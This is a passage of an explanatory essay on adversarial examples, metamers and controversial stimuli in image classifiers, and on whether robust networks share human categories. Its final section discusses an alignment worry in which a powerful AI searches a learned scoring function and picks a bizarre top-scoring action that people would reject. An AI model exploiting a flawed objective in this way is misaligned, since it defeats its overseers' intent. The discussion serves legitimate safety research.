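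People might have peculiarities of the same kind. Nobody can compute a person's metamers to check, because that would require complete access to the activity of the brain. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarially trained models and the filtered AlexNet had fewer peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have so many. That is a good reason to think the number can vary, but it does not show how many human vision has.

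These findings seem to conflict with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on large, varied datasets converge on the same representations (Mineault, 2026, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*), but both can be partly true. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarities between objects in 162 networks' representations into dimensions. Some dimensions reappeared in many networks and others were specific to one. The shared dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on what the picture showed. Networks with more shared dimensions also better predicted activity in monkey IT cortex and people's similarity judgements. Networks may therefore represent the main similarities between ordinary objects in the same way, while each is insensitive to different changes to a picture.

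Standard comparisons with the brain do not detect the peculiarities that metamers reveal. Feather and colleagues found no reliable correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and its Brain-Score results for four areas of the ventral stream. Similarly, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but differed when researchers used them to make images intended to control the firing of neurons in monkeys.

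Metamers are a weak test in one respect, because the search starts from noise and nothing requires the result to resemble a photograph. A network may process natural pictures much as people do and still fail on images unlike those it was trained on. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth images, the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet became easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

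### Changing a picture as much as the network allows

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) kept their images closer to natural ones by using a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They started with a reference picture that strongly activated one of a classifier's category units, such as the one for "cup". An evolutionary program then varied the numbers and selected candidates that kept the unit's response close to its original strength while changing the responses at some earlier stage as much as possible.

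When the program maximised the difference in pixel values, it mostly altered brightness and contrast. When it maximised the difference at a middle layer, it altered texture and colour, and at a deep layer it altered the viewpoint or the number of objects. Each set shows changes that have little effect on whether the classifier labels an image "cup".

Twenty-five people sorted such images into 12 categories. At every stage the program used, they recognised images made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 better than those made with an ordinary one. They recognised the adversarially trained network's images best when the program worked on pixels and less well at deeper stages, but recognised the ordinary network's images best at the deep layer. The advantage of adversarial training therefore shrank with depth.

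People recognised the images that most strongly activated a category unit in the adversarially trained network about as well as they recognised natural photographs. These images alone would have made the network seem more like human vision than it was. The differences became apparent only when the program moved away from these ideal examples.

The downward trend does not occur with all adversarial training. The network in this experiment was trained with a cap on the total size of the perturbation. When the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained with a cap on the change to each pixel, other robust networks recognised its images equally well or better as depth increased. No people took this version of the test.

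The images are also only approximately equivalent for the classifier. In one set of measurements, the unit responded to them 34% more weakly on average than to the reference. The generator tends to produce natural-looking pictures, so it may hide some of the peculiarities that appear when a search starts from noise.

### Does adversarial training give human categories?

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, and the more recognisable metamers are some evidence that the remaining features are the ones people use. But the training only requires the label to stay the same within a small distance of each training picture, so it does not determine where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should lie among pictures farther away.

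Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined those boundaries with controversial stimuli, images made so that two models confidently give them different labels. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For each image, they picked two of the classifiers and assigned them different target categories, A and B. A program then searched through the pictures that an image generator can produce for one that minimises

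−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the probability that one classifier gives category A, and p₂(B) is the probability that the other gives category B. If both are 0.9, the total is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other is 0.1, the total is 2.31, so an image scores badly when only one of the two probabilities is high.

Reznik and colleagues paired four classifiers in all six possible ways. With eight categories, including lions, race cars and container ships, there were 56 ways to assign the two classifiers in a pair different targets. The researchers kept three images for each combination, 1,008 in total. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image. They chose between the two target categories without a time limit and reported how confident they were. The table shows how often different predictors agreed with an individual person's choice, where guessing would give 50%.

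| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to split two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on average | All | 67.3% |
| Another person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | Made to split a given classifier from another | 85.0–86.8% |

### Why the four classifiers score 50%

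The poor result in the first row comes largely from how the researchers made the images. For every image, two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way choice, so a person always agrees with one and disagrees with the other. The average over the four classifiers therefore has to be 50%, whatever people answer.

Much better classifiers would produce the same average. Suppose two classifiers each agree with people on 95% of pictures and make their errors independently. In a two-way choice, they give different answers on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the pictures. Exactly one of them agrees with people on each of those pictures, so selecting only the disagreements lowers their average agreement with people from 95% to 50%.

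Individual classifiers can still score above or below 50% with this method. Reznik and colleagues simulated people's choices as if they followed the predictions of one of the four classifiers, and that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The other three would then have to average about 38%. The actual scores are nearly equal, so none of the four appears much closer to people than the rest.

The classifiers also disagreed with people about images that people found unambiguous. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four classifiers agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of the other viewers matched theirs more than 92% of the time. For each classifier, the search can evidently find images that people classify confidently and consistently but that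 the classifier confidently gets wrong. When the researchers took degrees of confidence into account, they found a weak correspondence with people for the two convolutional networks and no reliable one for the transformers.

### A fairer comparison

The 17 other classifiers were not used to make or select the images, so the method did not prevent them from agreeing with people on every one. Their average agreement with people, 67.3%, should be compared with the 81.3% agreement between two individuals. The figure for a majority of nine people is higher because a majority evens out individual quirks, which a single classifier still has, as a single person does. The classifiers were about 17 points above guessing, and people were about 31 points above it. The classifiers agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people.

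Even this comparison may favour people, because the 17 classifiers were trained in broadly similar ways to the original four and may share some of the mistakes that the search was designed to find. No one searched for images that would mislead a particular person. The 67.3% figure also comes from unusual images, and agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

The study gives good evidence that robust classifiers do not have human category boundaries, but it does not show whether adversarial training brings them closer, because all 21 classifiers had been made robust and there was no ordinary one for comparison. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on small pictures in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary network gave different answers. Adversarial training may therefore increase agreement with people, but more robustness does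 not seem to increase it further. Among the 17 classifiers, neither accuracy on ordinary pictures nor accuracy under attack reliably predicted agreement with people, just as robustness had not predicted how recognisable a network's metamers were.

### Training on human similarity judgements

Adversarial training teaches a network which tiny changes to ignore, but not which things people consider alike. Researchers can teach that more directly by training the network on people's judgments of similarity. In a common task, a person sees three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a lorry, and picks the odd one out. If the person picks the lorry, training adjusts the network so that its responses to the cat and the dog are more similar to each other than either is to its response to the lorry.

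*When AI “thinks” like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes a 2025 Nature paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. People organise what they know at several levels, so a tabby is a cat, an animal and a living thing. The paper argues that neural networks do not capture all these levels accurately. The researchers trained a "teacher" network to imitate human similarity judgements, then adjusted other trained networks to reproduce the similarities between pictures that the teacher had learned. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements better at several levels and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

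The teacher extends a limited number of human judgements to many more pictures, though it may also pass on its own errors. Because people base their judgements on what they can see, this training does not directly train a network to stop using faint patterns. A network could place cats near dogs and far from lorries, as people do, and still change its answer when a perturbation alters those patterns.

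A network's individual features may also remain hard for people to understand. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people what activates a feature and asked them to predict where it would respond in a new picture. People found this consistently harder for general-purpose transformers and those trained without labels than for transformers trained with labels.

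## What do these features show about whether models share human categories?

If two people give the same labels to a thousand photographs, they probably mean the same things by "cat" and "deer". Predictive features that people do not use suggest an argument against drawing the same conclusion about a person and a classifier:

1. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label.
2. Some predictive features are ones that people do not use.
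3. A classifier and a person can therefore agree on the test images while sorting them by different properties.
4. They may then disagree about unusual images, in which those properties come apart.

The argument would also answer Jo and Bengio's question of how a network can do so well on new photographs if it has not learned high-level concepts. It can succeed because the new photographs contain the same low-level patterns as those it was trained on.

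### From shared labels to shared categories

The training loss rewards any predictive feature, but a trained network does not use them all. Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet lost some of its information about shape during training even when shape predicted the label perfectly, so the network's design and training procedure also affect which features survive. The argument would fail if these influences happened to favour the features people use, but nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do. The argument requires only the weaker premise that training does not penalise a feature because people ignore it.

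The main evidence for such features comes from the networks that learned from relabelled pictures. Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples exploit a classifier's flaws rather than predictive features, but the argument requires only that some predictive features are foreign to people. A more serious objection is that people may respond to these features too. In *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, the philosopher Buckner (2021) draws on Zhou and Firestone's experiments to suggest that networks may reproduce human judgements of resemblance, but cannot tell an image that merely resembles an object from one that appears to show it. Buckner adds that young children and adult chimpanzees also struggle with this distinction, and that nobody had trained the networks to make it.

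The evidence for this objection is weak. Dujmović and colleagues found that people mostly stop agreeing with the networks when the other labels on offer also fit the image. The faintest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested had far too small an effect to explain how people recognise a cat.

The argument is weakest where it infers different categories from the use of different properties. A doctor may recognise measles by the rash and a laboratory by antibodies in the blood, yet both are identifying measles. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, and if they conflict, the doctor orders another test. People also treat a cat's outline as inconclusive, since they know that a cat-shaped cake is not a cat. A trained classifier simply outputs the label with the highest score, without checking it against further evidence. It therefore has a category only in the limited sense that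 it gives a label to some images and not to others.

High accuracy does not show that a model has put the boundary between two categories in the right place. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million others, yet its boundary, an ellipsoid, was in the wrong place along most of its axes.

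A simplified version shows how this can happen. Take 500 dimensions, and suppose the network answers "inner" whenever

Σ_i a_i · x_i² < 1

where x_i is the point's position in dimension i. Let the weight a_i be 0.4 in half of the dimensions and 1.2 in the other half. Both halves contribute about equally to the squared length of a random point, so the total is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and 0.8 × 1.3² ≈ 1.35 on the outer one. An error would require about three quarters of the squared length to fall in one half of the dimensions, roughly eight standard deviations from the average. But a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along an axis with a weight of 1.2 has a total of 1.2, and the network answers "outer". Points on the outer sphere along the other axes go wrong in the opposite way. This network uses the right property, distance from the centre, and its boundary is still wrong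 along every axis.

If people call an adversarial image a cat and a network calls it a deer, they are applying the labels to different sets of images, regardless of who is right. The disagreement is therefore relevant to whether they share categories, even though the image is artificial. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that there is usually no fact about what such an image "really" depicts, which is a good reason not to call the network's answer a mistake.

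People also disagree with one another about odd images. Some saw the dress in a famous online photograph as blue and others as gold, but this need not mean that they had different concepts of blue. Disagreement between models and people should therefore be compared with disagreement among people. When Reznik and colleagues tested people on controversial stimuli, classifiers not used to make the images agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

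Despite these objections, agreement in labels still does not prove shared categories. Showing that the categories differ requires evidence from actual disagreements. Researchers have found such evidence for particular classifiers, mostly with unusual images, and it concerns only the thin sense of "category".

The difference might also shrink as networks grow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the Universality of Learned Concepts, a conjecture that all sufficiently large neural systems develop the same concepts, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. People and image classifiers may not meet that condition, since people learn about cats from living animals that move and can scratch, while a classifier learns from labelled photographs.

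Some researchers look for shared concepts in a network's internal activity instead of its answers. In experiments with convolutional networks, *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found coherent internal representations for familiar concepts but not for unfamiliar or shifted ones. The paper extends the test to language models, using pairs of topics that range from computer science and Shakespeare, which readers easily tell apart, to hate speech and other speech, which trained annotators often disagree about. But a coherent representation does not have to match a human concept, since a network could also coherently represent a category like "anything with the faint deer pattern".

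### Green, grue and faint patterns

Many rules fit the same labelled examples, so the examples alone cannot show which rule a network has learned. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for science in general with an invented colour word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds to be green after t, not blue. Goodman asked what justifies extending "green" to new cases but not "grue", and called this the new riddle of induction.

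"Grue" seems contrived to us because we define it using "green", "blue" and a date. People who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green afterwards) would instead define green as "grue before t, bleen afterwards", so "green" would be the word that mentioned a date. Goodman concluded that we favour green only because we have always used it. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped our senses to pick out properties that helped our ancestors survive, so those that seem natural to us at least have a record of success.

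Buckner applies the riddle to classifiers. "Looks like a deer" and "has the faint pattern that goes with deer" fit many of the same photographs, but only the second fits a picture of a cat that has been altered to contain the pattern. Quine's answer supports relying on the visible property, but only for the kinds of thing our ancestors had to deal with. It gives no reason to trust our sense of similarity about things like protein molecules. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon that sense in favour of whatever properties led to the best-confirmed theories.

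Progress in some sciences may depend on features that people cannot grasp. Buckner's example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold. In its first competition, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it used patterns spread along the whole protein chain, which might resemble the non-robust features in photographs.

The comparison with grue understates the evidence for the faint patterns, because researchers can test them on new photographs straight away, whereas no observation before time t can support green over grue. The patterns have passed such tests, but mostly on photographs much like the training ones, so they have been shown to work on a narrower range of photographs than the properties people see.

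### Neither noise nor a property of the object

Buckner argues that a pattern that keeps predicting the label, and so is not noise, may still be an artefact rather than a property of the object. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. In lens flare, for example, a photograph taken towards the sun shows bright discs that are not in the scene. The discs carry information about where the light came from and how strong it was, but their appearance depends largely on the lens.

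The Doppler effect shows how an artefact can mislead one person and inform another. Suppose a train's horn sounds at a steady 400 hertz while the train passes a listener at 30 metres per second. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so the listener hears

f₁ = 400 · 340 / (340 − 30) ≈ 439 hertz as the train approaches

f₂ = 400 · 340 / (340 + 30) ≈ 368 hertz as it moves away

A naive listener concludes that the horn changed its pitch, which is false. A listener who understands the effect can calculate the train's speed from the two pitches, without knowing the true pitch of the horn:

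v = 340 · (f₁ − f₂) / (f₁ + f₂) = 340 · 71 / 807 ≈ 30 metres per second

The faint patterns in photographs could be artefacts in this sense. Suppose that the way convolutional networks process photographs of deer always produces a certain response. Separately trained networks would all come to rely on that response, it would help them classify new photographs, and a perturbation that triggered it in one network would fool the others. Transfer and accuracy on new photographs are evidence against a flaw peculiar to one network, but they cannot rule out an artefact that many networks share. Network processing has caused artefacts before. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures until researchers traced the patterns to a processing step and found ways to reduce them.

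Buckner also argues against dismissing the faint patterns as artefacts too quickly. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor where most people have three, so a bird's plumage may have real contrasts that we cannot see. A network might likewise detect something real that people miss.

The word "artefact" is also hard to define, because the same pattern can be misleading for one purpose and useful for another. For example, when a program approximates a sudden jump with a sum of smooth waves, the curve overshoots beside the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, however many waves the program adds (the Gibbs phenomenon). In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help a doctor time the beats, but it could cause a serious error if the doctor used the curve's height to set a pacemaker's voltage. This makes Buckner's third option less distinct than it appears. Calling a faint pattern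 an artefact warns us not to take it at face value, but we still need to know where it comes from to decide how to use it.

To trace the patterns' origins, Buckner proposes first sorting them into kinds, using Goh's two examples. A "containment" mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one, much as grue mixes green with blue, and researchers could always replace it with its robust part. An "ensemble" combines many weak features. Buckner would keep ensembles because they can add up to something useful and robust. But the ensembles Goh found in CIFAR-10 were useful and still fragile, so that reason does not apply to them.

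Buckner also recommends triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and trusting what they all find. This works only if the methods do not share a source of error. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) gives an example in which nine mathematical models of concepts categorised a crowbar. People class it as a carpenter's tool, but four of the models placed it among the birds. Their agreement is weak evidence because all four used the same numerical representation as input. Networks trained with labels on the same photographs may likewise agree only because they share training data.

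Another way to test whether a pattern is an artefact is to see whether changing it changes anything else. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where flickering sunlight brought on a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but preventing it with medicine would not have changed the forest. If scientists could use AlphaFold's patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the patterns were more than artefacts. The test is harder to apply to photographs, because editing pixels cannot separate an artefact from a real property of the animal. Adding the faint deer pattern to a picture does not produce a deer, but neither does drawing a deer's outline.

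### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Features that people cannot see also make a classifier's answers harder to explain. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, we cannot expect explanations that are both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation has to identify what the answer depends on, and if that includes a pattern nobody can see, the explanation will mean little to people. They add that methods designed to produce more human-looking explanations may hide the features the model uses. In their view, solving this problem requires building human preferences into the training.

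This depends on what "meaningful" requires. People understand many things they cannot see, such as radio waves, and the earlier example of 10,000 weak pixels completely explains an invisible feature. Buckner likewise treats ease of understanding as only one virtue of an explanation, which scientists can trade against others such as precision and fit with established theory. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term Explanatory Optimism for the conjecture that there are explanations people could understand. The claim by Ilyas and colleagues is most convincing for heat maps, which mark a region and leave viewers to see what matters there.

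In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) remove imperceptible cues from images before training. They first tried this on 20,000 pictures of faces. They altered half of the pictures by adding a small white square and darkening the pixels by a tenth every two rows. A small vision transformer told the altered pictures from the others perfectly, but its heat map covered the striped areas and missed the square. They then smoothed the pictures with a bilateral filter and trained the network again. Accuracy was 99.8%, and the heat map moved to the square.

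The researchers next trained classifiers to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. A classifier trained on ordinary pictures scored 99.97%, and one trained on filtered pictures scored 98.57%. The ordinary classifier scored 50% on filtered pictures, the same as guessing. The researchers also showed 84 people fake faces with a heat map from each classifier, and asked which map was closer to their own reasons for thinking the face was fake. About 82% more often chose the maps from the classifier trained on filtered pictures, which tended to highlight visible faults such as mismatched earrings or strange teeth.

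The filtered classifier's maps were also more faithful. When the researchers deleted the 20% of pixels that the maps ranked highest, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance, compared with about 75% when they deleted random pixels. The ordinary classifier kept about 99% accuracy without the pixels its maps ranked highest, but fell to chance when the researchers deleted random ones. Its cue was apparently spread over the whole picture, so scattered deletions did more damage than the loss of a few regions.

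These results support Ilyas and colleagues, because the better explanations describe a different classifier. The 1.4-point loss of accuracy also matters more than it seems, because the error rate rose almost fiftyfold, from 0.03% to 1.43%. The filter removes only one kind of cue, so the new classifier may still use others that people cannot see.

The participants' preferences are weaker evidence than the deletion test. About 73% felt they had become better at spotting fakes, but the researchers did not test whether they had. Buckner describes an experiment in which people rated explanations for the moves of a program that plays the video game *Frogger*. They preferred explanations borrowed from human players to more accurate ones, even though the borrowed explanations had no causal link to the program's decisions. People also give inaccurate explanations of their own choices. In studies of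 choice blindness, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with another, and most people readily explain why they picked the replacement.

Another response is to teach people the cue. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's showed that this can work when people have overlooked the cue. But someone has to find the cue first, and people's success does not prove that the network uses the same one. Participants in Malhotra and colleagues' study failed to learn some plainly visible cues even when they knew what kind to look for. If the eye cannot register the pattern, people would also need an instrument or a processed image to make it visible.

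### Do networks learn the concepts their trainers intend?

Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, treat adversarial examples as a small version of the question of whether a system trained on human judgements learns what people meant by them. One post is titled *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, where "alignment" means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The method it discusses classifies several noisy, lower-resolution copies of an image at once, an idea inspired by the eye's rapid movements.

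*Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns that a network trained to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set" of images that includes obvious non-birds and omits obvious birds. This mismatch may do little harm when the images are ordinary photographs. It would be more dangerous if a powerful AI system used a learned function to score how good actions were, then searched a vast number of possible actions for the highest score. The function could be right about nearly all ordinary actions and still give the top score to a bizarre one that people would reject.

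The essay connects this worry to a 2018 exchange between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradually adjusting their weights would always have such squiggles, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

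The essay tentatively supports Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained classifiers to withstand perturbations of up to size 10, then computed perturbations of up to size 30 that changed the classifiers' answers. By comparison, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The perturbations also changed what people reported seeing in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of size 30 had no effect. So robust classifiers and people are sensitive to some of the same small changes. But other changes might affect only the classifiers, and the controversial stimuli show that robust classifiers can still classify images differently from people, even when people find the images unambiguous.

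In the comments, one reader argues that adversarial training treats symptoms and would be hard to extend to an AI system's judgements about actions. The trainers would have to know what kinds of attack to expect and the right answer in each case. They can assume that a slightly altered photograph keeps its label, but no such rule covers the strange situations a powerful system might bring about. Asking people to judge each situation would be slow, and human judgement may have adversarial examples too.

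Another reader replies that networks rely less on fine detail as they grow. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters had a shape bias of 87%, close to the human 96%, but it is unclear how much of this came from size and how much from researchers' efforts to make networks more like people. A high shape bias is also weak evidence of shared categories, because Feather and colleagues found that training on stylised pictures, which raises shape bias, did not make a network's metamers more recognisable to people.

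The essay also considers a more hopeful argument, based on an observation by the AI researcher Katja Grace. Image generators produce realistic faces with nostrils, although nobody wrote a rule about nostrils, so perhaps networks can learn human values the same way, without anyone listing them all. A commenter objects that drawing a typical face would not turn up strange cases. A search for the highest possible score would be more likely to do so, and a generator's realistic faces are no evidence about what such a search would find.
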